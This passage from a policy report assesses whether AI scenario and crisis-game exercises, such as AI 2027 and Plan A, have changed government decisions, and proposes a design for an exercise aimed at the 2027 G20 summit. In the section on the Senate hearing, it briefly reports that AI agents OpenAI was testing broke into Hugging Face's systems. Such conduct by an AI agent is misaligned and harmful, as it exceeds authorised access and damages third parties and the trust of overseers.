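The next sign of influence is access to lawmakers. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He asked for much more transparency from AI companies and for a cut in the share of their computing power that goes to AI research and development, from around half at OpenAI and Anthropic to, for example, 10% (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Both requests are in the spirit of Plan A, but he did not mention Plan A in his five-minute statement.

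The senators also had a more urgent reason to hold the hearing. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that this incident dominated the session. The other witnesses included the heads of two organisations that test AI models. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and was already well known for *AI 2027*, so the subcommittee could easily have invited him even if Plan A had never existed.

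The senators did not agree on slowing down either. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would not slow down too, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. To show that Plan A had changed a senator's view, an evaluator would need to know what that senator thought before reading it, and there is no sign that any of them had read it.

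The bill closest to the subject, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September, would permanently ban superintelligence, whereas Plan A proposes that several countries build it slowly. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders justifying the ban by what the leaders of AI companies say about losing control. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reports that he had also arranged a private briefing for senators with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two other speakers. The bill can therefore be explained without Plan A.

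Supporters of Plan A have had trouble finding legislation to back. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a reader of the forum LessWrong asked what anyone was doing to implement the plan and which bill to recommend to politicians. The replies turned into an argument about whether a complete halt to AI progress would be better.

What company leaders say has changed slightly more. Kokotajlo told the senators that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Elon Musk, had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not yet done so in any meaningful way. He did not credit Plan A with their agreement. If he is right, this is at most a changed view (the second level), and the Hugging Face incident is a more obvious cause than a scenario.

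How harshly to judge this record depends on what the exercises were meant to achieve. In a reply to a reader, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that the group's first priority was to be correct, its second was to explain its ideas to a wide audience, and targeting specific powerful groups was "maybe third priority". One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A thread* could not tell who the plan was for, saying that politicians do not know or care about some of its more exotic topics. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right thing even to an audience that was probably not going to listen.

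### Government scenarios

Exploratory scenarios have reached officials more directly, partly because officials have written some of them. In 2023 Britain's Government Office for Science consulted over 70 experts about AI in 2030. It picked five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how closely countries would cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Staff removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

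The Government Office for Science published these scenarios only in April 2025 and released a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. In the foreword to the new set, the government's chief scientific adviser writes that officials across government have used the first set to test policies. According to the executive summary, they are "in regular demand".

This is better evidence than a nonprofit's claim to have influenced a ministry, because it comes from inside the government. But the office that makes the claim also made the scenarios, and neither the foreword nor the executive summary names a policy that changed. Testing a policy against five futures may well lead officials to leave it unchanged. The science ministry and the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, worked on the second set of scenarios. This is somewhat stronger evidence, because they would have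 had less reason to do so if they had found the first set useless.

The British scenarios therefore barely reach the fourth level, a funded programme, because the programme consists of more scenarios. Departments' internal papers could contain evidence of a changed decision. The first set of scenarios stayed unpublished for about two years, so outsiders could not have traced its early use.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has also followed up on its own scenarios. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* set out five scenarios, from a plateau in progress to AI systems that automate their own improvement, and its *AI Preparedness* then used them to choose twenty policy options for Europe. This takes the scenarios closer to a decision, since officials can adopt a policy option. However, it is evidence of follow-up by the organisers, not by anyone in government.

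### Crisis games

In a simulation, people are put in a situation and asked to act. The oldest well-known one about advanced AI is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that academics had been developing the game since 2019 and that its results supported the fear that competition would lead companies to adopt unsafe technology. The article is good evidence that the game has received press attention.

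*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, summarises four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the most senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommended how the government should respond to an AI crisis. Nobody outside the room had to follow the recommendations, so they are outputs of the exercise and not yet an effect on decisions.

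An American cybersecurity exercise has the clearest link to an official document. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia with more than 50 people from government and industry. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described it as the first federal exercise of its kind. According to *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025), a short blog summary, CISA was using lessons from this and a second exercise to shape a playbook for handling AI security incidents.

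A playbook that agencies follow would count as a changed decision, the fifth level. However, CISA ran the exercise and was also writing the playbook, and it would presumably have written some guidance anyway. The exercise probably affected the playbook's contents. Similarly, the backcasting studies in South Africa and Winterswijk shaped plans that governments were already preparing. CISA's exercise also dealt with an attack that could happen next week, so it is weak evidence of whether officials will act on a vision of 2040.

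Members of Congress have taken part in at least one game. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put members and staff of two House committees through a crisis over Taiwan. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that they had to respond to AI-backed cyberattacks on American infrastructure. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), Representative Michael McCaul afterwards called it an important exercise and said that this was the time to gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race".

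This evidence, unusually, comes from a decision-maker. But McCaul also mentioned extensive briefings from companies, and a game that opens with a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan is likely to confirm the views of anyone already worried about China. His statement shows that he valued the game, but without a record of his views beforehand, it can't show whether the game changed his mind.

### Did *AI 2027* change American policy?

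*AI 2027* is the strongest candidate for an influential AI scenario, although it is a forecast rather than a backcasting study. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read it. About a year later, the Trump administration, which had abolished its predecessor's rules on AI safety testing, began to plan its own tests. This sequence alone does not show that *AI 2027* influenced the decision.

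In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the United States did not sign a declaration on responsible AI at the summit that more than 60 countries, including China, had signed.

It is also well established that Vance read *AI 2027*, because he said so himself, but much less clear that he changed his mind. Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause too. This answer was more open than his Paris speech would suggest. But Douthat had raised the subject, and nobody had asked Vance the same question before he read the scenario. *AI 2027* also centres on a race with a Chinese company, so it could have strengthened his worry about China as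 easily as his worry about AI.

Policy did not follow at first. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the administration spent its first year dismantling the safety efforts it had inherited. But by early May 2026, officials were considering an executive order on vetting new models, and the Commerce Department had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

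Journalists who covered the change gave other reasons for it, and none of the accounts cited here credits a scenario. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed it to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at exploiting software flaws that the government saw it as a risk to national security. The Week's *AI* summarised an account in The Verge that gave three causes: Mythos had alarmed security officials, other countries had begun to write their own AI rules, and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and an opponent of regulation, had lost his post in March.

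The timing also favours Mythos. Suppose that *AI 2027* alone caused the change, and that it was equally likely to do so in any of the 13 months between its publication and early May 2026. The chance that the change would come in the last of those months is:

1/13 ≈ 8%

If Mythos caused the change, the change had to come at about that time, so the chance of that timing might be 80% (an invented figure). The timing is therefore about ten times more likely if Mythos caused the change than if the scenario did. If anything, this ratio is too low, because people talked about the scenario most in the weeks after it came out.

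Some influences came too late to explain the change in May but make any subsequent changes harder to attribute. Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI on 15 May, and Vance soon praised it as "profound", according to *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* (2026). Two days after praising it, he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans, not machines, must make decisions about life and death. The National Catholic Register's *Vance, Echoing Pope Leo's Encyclical, Says Decisions About Life and Death* (2026) connected the speech to the encyclical. The link is plausible because the subject and dates match and Vance had just endorsed the text. No policy speech has echoed *AI 2027* in a comparable way. In July, the Hugging Face incident gave politicians a real case to discuss instead of a fictional one.

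The rapid improvement of AI systems in 2025 and 2026 is also a common cause behind most of this. It made a scenario about rapid progress more believable and gave officials reasons to worry that didn't depend on the scenario. The scenario would therefore have looked influential even if no official had read it closely.

The calculation does not rule out a smaller, indirect effect. Officials who had read *AI 2027* may have understood sooner why Mythos mattered, or argued for a stronger response. That would count as a changed view, the second level, which is quite possible for Vance and some of the staff around him. But the administration would very probably have started testing models at about the same time without *AI 2027*. A larger effect would be more believable if a memo from April 2026 cited the scenario, or if an official remembered using it to persuade a colleague.

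The scenario's most certain effect is on its authors' own work. Its success gave them an audience for Plan A and probably helped Kokotajlo get his seat at the Senate hearing.

### Evaluations and the short time so far

Formal evaluations of AI foresight exercises are hard to find. Researchers have analysed past games of Intelligence Rising, but behaviour in a game does not show what players did differently at work afterwards. The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from teaching. *Educating a Responsible AI Workforce* (2025) describes two lectures on AI policy, with an in-class game, that researchers added to a graduate machine learning course in 2024. They surveyed students before and after, and judged that the lectures had engaged them.

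That was not a foresight exercise, and its participants were students, who don't make government decisions. Such a survey also can't separate the effect of the game from that of the lectures around it. Still, the organisers of the AI exercises could have surveyed participants in much the same way with little effort. Even a good result would only have reached the second level, which the household food study also reached before its proposals failed.

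None of the AI exercises is old enough for a ten-year follow-up. Intelligence Rising, the oldest, reaches its tenth year in 2029, but most of its games will reach theirs later. The contest's follow-up will be due in 2032 and Plan A's in 2036.

The contest is more than four years old, and both of the successful Dutch studies had a funded research programme within three years. The lack of any visible programme is mild evidence that the contest will not produce one. For Plan A, the lack of a programme is almost no evidence, because at the same stage, five months after the meat study, Profetas was only an idea that some scientists had.

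An early success would also be hard to interpret, partly because it might not last. The Dutch environment ministry's interest in meat alternatives, for example, lasted only a few years. If a government adopted one of Plan A's transparency rules next spring, that would count as an effect of the plan only if the plan had influenced the people who wrote the rule, and a later government could still drop the rule.

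Plan A places the crucial agreement in 2029 and forecasts superintelligence around 2030 without it. If those dates are even roughly right, a follow-up after ten years, in 2036, would come well after the decisions Plan A was meant to influence. Interviewing officials now would not show whether any effect will last, but the officials would still have their drafts and emails from the spring of 2026 and could check when they first heard of the scenario.

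## How to set up an AI pathway exercise so that it can affect decisions and be judged

Organisers who want an AI pathway exercise to affect a decision should choose the decision first, find out who will make it, and plan everything else around that person's deadline. In most AI exercises so far, the organisers described a future first and looked for readers afterwards.

### How much time there is

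One suitable decision is the Manchester Compact, an agreement on AI safety that Britain wants from the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. As Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), the British prime minister announced the plan in September 2026. Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The Dutch studies moved much more slowly:

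| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Meat study begins (early 1993) to Profetas begins (late 1999) | Nearly 7 years |
| First land-use workshop (January 1994) to Winterswijk programme begins (late 1999) | Nearly 6 years |
| First discussion of Profetas (1995) to its start | About 4 years |
| Decision to continue in Winterswijk (July 1997) to the programme's start | Over 2 years |
| First household food workshop to the second | 14 months |
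| First reports of the Manchester plan to the summit | 14 months |
| AI agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) to the Senate hearing | 2 to 3 months |

An exercise that began in January 2027 and kept to the pace of the meat study would have a research programme in late 2033. AI companies release new models every few months, so its vision would be badly out of date by then.

But much of the Dutch delay came from looking for money. Quist adds that having to apply for each Winterswijk project separately made it harder to prove that the project was new. If money had been set aside in advance, both Profetas and the Winterswijk programme could probably have started a year or more earlier.

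### Six steps

None of the steps below has strong support. "Moderate" means the same pattern appears in more than one set of studies. "Weak" means the evidence is mixed or comes mainly from Quist's three cases. "Untested" means the step is supported only by reasoning, with no evidence from past exercises.

| Step | Support | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name a decision, its owner and its date | Moderate | After a month, the organisers still describe their audience as "policymakers" |
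| 2. Get senior backing and co-funding | Weak to moderate | Senior people speak at the launch and send juniors to the meetings |
| 3. Record participants' plans before the first workshop | Untested | The answers are so vague that any outcome would fit them |
| 4. Compare several visions briefly, then develop one | Weak | Critics stop coming |
| 5. Reserve money and a person for follow-up | Weak | The team spends the reserve on finishing the report |
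| 6. Check effects after one, three and five years | Untested | Nobody outside the team has agreed to do the checking |

The South African water strategy, the British flood project and the Winterswijk land-use plan all fed into documents that officials had to write anyway. Organisers can look for similar opportunities using what Kishita and colleagues call "what-how-who analysis", which asks what must change, how, and who must do it. For AI, they should also ask "by when", and continue the analysis until every "who" is an office with the power to act.

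The drawback is that an official who already has to make a decision will make it with or without the exercise, so the exercise may have little effect. Organisers may also neglect large questions that no government is about to settle. They can skip this step to raise such a question, but they should then promise only changed views and new contacts.

A senior backer can take the exercise's results into meetings that the organisers can't attend. But backers leave, so it is safer to have both a minister and a permanent official.

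Co-funding shows commitment, but it is riskier for AI than it was for meat alternatives because the companies with the most money would be paying for advice about rules that apply to them. Staff time is a better contribution. A ministry that lends an official for one day a week also shows commitment, and the official learns the arguments well enough to defend them later.

Before the first workshop, each participant should write down what their organisation intends to do about the subject in the next year, what it will spend and how likely the plan is to go ahead. An outside evaluator should keep the answers confidential. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether an organisation changed its plans or carried out what it already intended. Some officials will refuse, and others may behave differently because they know someone will check.

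If more organisations apply than there are places, the organisers can learn much more by drawing lots. For example, if 40 apply for 20 places, the evaluator can ask all 40 the same questions a year later. The difference between the answers of those who got places and those who didn't is an estimate of how attending changed their views and contacts. This can't measure the effect on the decision itself, because the decision's owner has to attend in any case.

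**Follow-up.** The household food partnerships collapsed after their applications failed, and nobody had the job of trying again. With a deadline a few months away, it is better to appoint a vision champion at the start, as the Dutch programme did when it recruited Hans Linsen for the meat study. In Quist's sketch of an ideal study, the champion comes forward during the process. Quist found that the organisers of all three studies had sought commitment throughout, so the champion should be meeting the decision's owner well before the report exists.

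Reserving money for follow-up leaves less for analysis, and a paid champion may keep a bad idea under consideration. Releasing the reserve in parts reduces this risk.

Quist recommended government monitoring after finding none for the three studies he traced. Evaluators should check for effects after five years because early effects can disappear. Five years is a long time in AI policy, so they should also interview people within weeks of the decision, while memories of who suggested what are fresh.

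### Does a single vision narrow the debate?

Quist advises organisers against keeping several visions in one study. This advice is open to a serious objection for AI, because some people want to halt progress towards superintelligence, some want to slow it down, and others doubt that superintelligence is coming. If organisers pick one vision at the start, they settle the question that many participants most want to argue about, and a sponsor could present the result as a consensus.

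It is best to debate several visions before choosing one. A short opening round can compare two or three, with separate participants for each. The organisers then develop the one that somebody is prepared to act on, and publish the objections beside it. Later partners can still adjust the details, as they did in the Dutch studies.

Quist also suggests testing a finished vision against different political outlooks. He takes the idea from the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, which built policy scenarios around outlooks such as socialism, conservatism and liberalism. The organisers of an AI exercise could check which proposals would survive a change from a government worried mainly about security to one worried mainly about growth. Those proposals are the safest to spend follow-up money on.

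This does not fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to choose, and the people with money will have more say. Quist is less strict in his sketch of an ideal study, where participants develop "one or several future visions". If the purpose is public debate, organisers should keep several visions and accept that less follow-up is likely.

### Working back from the Manchester summit

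The British government set out what it wants in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November. It proposes four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

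Andy Burnham, the prime minister, is responsible for the decision, since he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 summit, in Miami. Karpenko (2026), a reporter for the Russian news site Vesti, gives the summit dates as 14 and 15 December 2026.

An exercise that starts in January 2027 therefore can't take credit for the Compact or for any of the four guardrails, which the government published beforehand. It could try to make one of them more specific. For example, the statement calls for developers to be "quick to report incidents" but doesn't define an incident or give a deadline.

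A 24-hour deadline would be a poor choice for an evaluator to trace, because officials could easily copy the figure from Britain's cyber security bill, which already uses it for serious attacks on essential services. A definition of which incidents count when a company uses a model only internally would be more useful, and easier to trace if it appeared in a later draft.

Officials normally settle most of a summit text before the leaders arrive. The dates below assume that wording must reach British negotiators by June:

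| By | What the organisers need |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Money, an official who will receive the results, and participants' plans on file |
| March | A comparison of two or three visions, and a choice of one |
| May | Draft wording that lawyers, developers and specialists on American and Chinese policy have criticised |
| June | Two pages in the negotiators' hands |
| September | Answers to other governments' objections |
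| December | Interviews with the negotiators about where the final wording came from |

That leaves six months for work that took three to four years in the Dutch studies. Six months is enough for a single definition, but not for a full vision of society with advanced AI. Organisers who still have to raise money in January will probably miss the deadline.

Even a punctual exercise would have little control over the outcome. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico analysis, reports that even Britain's initial task of agreeing on technical standards faces American reservations and a tight timetable. Quist suspected in 2007 that getting participants to drive follow-up would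 be harder at national or international level.

The organisers should therefore have a second decision in mind. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the summit fails, the same definition could go into that law, which needs no other government's consent.

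### A hypothetical exercise with numbers

All the figures in this illustration are invented. The exercise runs from January to June 2027 and tries to get internal incidents included in reporting rules, first through the Compact and then through British law. It costs £500,000:

| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, preparation and participants' plans | £60,000 | 12% |
| Workshops and the vision | £120,000 | 24% |
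| Analysis and legal drafting | £120,000 | 24% |
| Follow-up | £150,000 | 30% |
| Outside evaluation | £50,000 | 10% |

The science ministry pays £100,000 and lends an official for one day a week, and a foundation pays the rest. AI companies lend staff but give no money.

No study has tested what share of the budget to keep for follow-up. Here, 30% pays for a half-time person for three years (£120,000) and for meetings and further drafting (£30,000). The organisers release £50,000 for the first year and the other £100,000 only if somebody outside the team has asked for more work.

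The evaluator counts the years from June 2027 and estimates the chance of each outcome with and without the exercise:

| Check | Outcome | With | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | At least three participating organisations still work together on reporting | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| One year | The Compact, or a standard published with it, covers internal incidents | 15% | 12% | 3 points |
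| Three years | An outside body funds a joint programme on incident reporting | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| Five years | British rules cover internal incidents | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

The last column matters most. British rules have a 40% chance of covering internal incidents, but nearly all of that chance exists without the exercise. If this were the only benefit, the cost of each extra success would be:

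£500,000 / 0.05 = £10 million

That could be good value if the rule helped prevent one serious accident. If the difference were one point instead of five, the cost would be £50 million. The exercise looks worse as a way to raise research money, at about £3.3 million for each extra programme, so funding the programme directly would be simpler.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rates at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need roughly 1,500 cases with an exercise and 1,500 without, which is too many to be practical. For a single exercise, the evaluator has to rely on dated drafts, participants' recorded plans and the memories of people who gain nothing by crediting the organisers.

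The organisers agree in advance that these results count as failure:

- **After one year:** no official outside the team can name a document in which they used the results, and no participating organisation has committed money or staff for another year.
- **After three years:** no outside body has paid for any follow-up, or the only thing it has paid for is more research by the organisers.
- **After five years:** no organisation has changed a rule, plan or regular budget in a way that dated evidence connects to the exercise.

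If British rules cover internal incidents but the drafts show that officials took the idea from elsewhere, the exercise still fails the five-year test. The Dutch meat and land-use studies would pass the three-year test, and the household study would fail it. This is only a rough check of the test, which draws on those same cases. A well-designed exercise can also fail through bad luck, so a failure is a reason to examine the design but doesn't prove that it was poor.

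### What effects to expect

A well-run AI exercise will probably create some lasting contacts between people who would not otherwise have worked together. It may well influence a research agenda too, since funders often need topics and researchers can take up a new one without anyone's permission. It could also plausibly introduce new vocabulary, which organisers can trace more easily if they give a concept an unusual name and search for it in later policy papers.

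A reasonable guess is that an exercise has a one in three chance of leading to a funded programme if a committed sponsor controls money for follow-up, and less than one in ten if the organisers have to win a grant afterwards. Some of those programmes would have existed anyway. The sponsor's importance fits the climate adaptation studies, where both successes had a government waiting for the results.

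Even with good access to ministers, an exercise has perhaps a one in a hundred chance of deciding a major policy, such as whether a country licenses AI models or signs a treaty. A more sensible aim is to influence a definition, a deadline or the choice of a research subject.

### Why AI could be different

AI decisions could be easier to influence than decisions about Dutch food and farming. A few companies and governments make the most important ones. A company can change its testing policy without building a factory or persuading shoppers to change what they eat. Governments are still writing many of the rules, and some have money to spend. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

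Politicians' priorities can also change quickly. Enikos reports that Burnham at first needed persuading to appoint a separate cabinet minister for AI, and was astonished by how much more serious the issue had become during his four months in office.

The same speed can hinder an exercise. A cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible, led to an urgent investigation and a review of every department's defences. Officials dealing with such an emergency have little time to consider a vision of 2040. A new AI model can also make a proposal obsolete after the workshop but before the report is finished.

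Competition is another obstacle. An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, whereas DSM could develop a mould protein regardless of what other food companies did. Companies also keep their most important plans secret, so participants may be unable to discuss them and evaluators may never see them. Backcasting had hardly been used outside sustainability when Quist wrote his thesis, so the best long-term evidence comes from a different kind of problem from AI.

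The effects of AI exercises will therefore probably appear and fade sooner than those of the Dutch studies. Having no visible effect after a year is a worse sign for an AI exercise than it was for the Winterswijk study, whose organisers were still looking for money at that stage.
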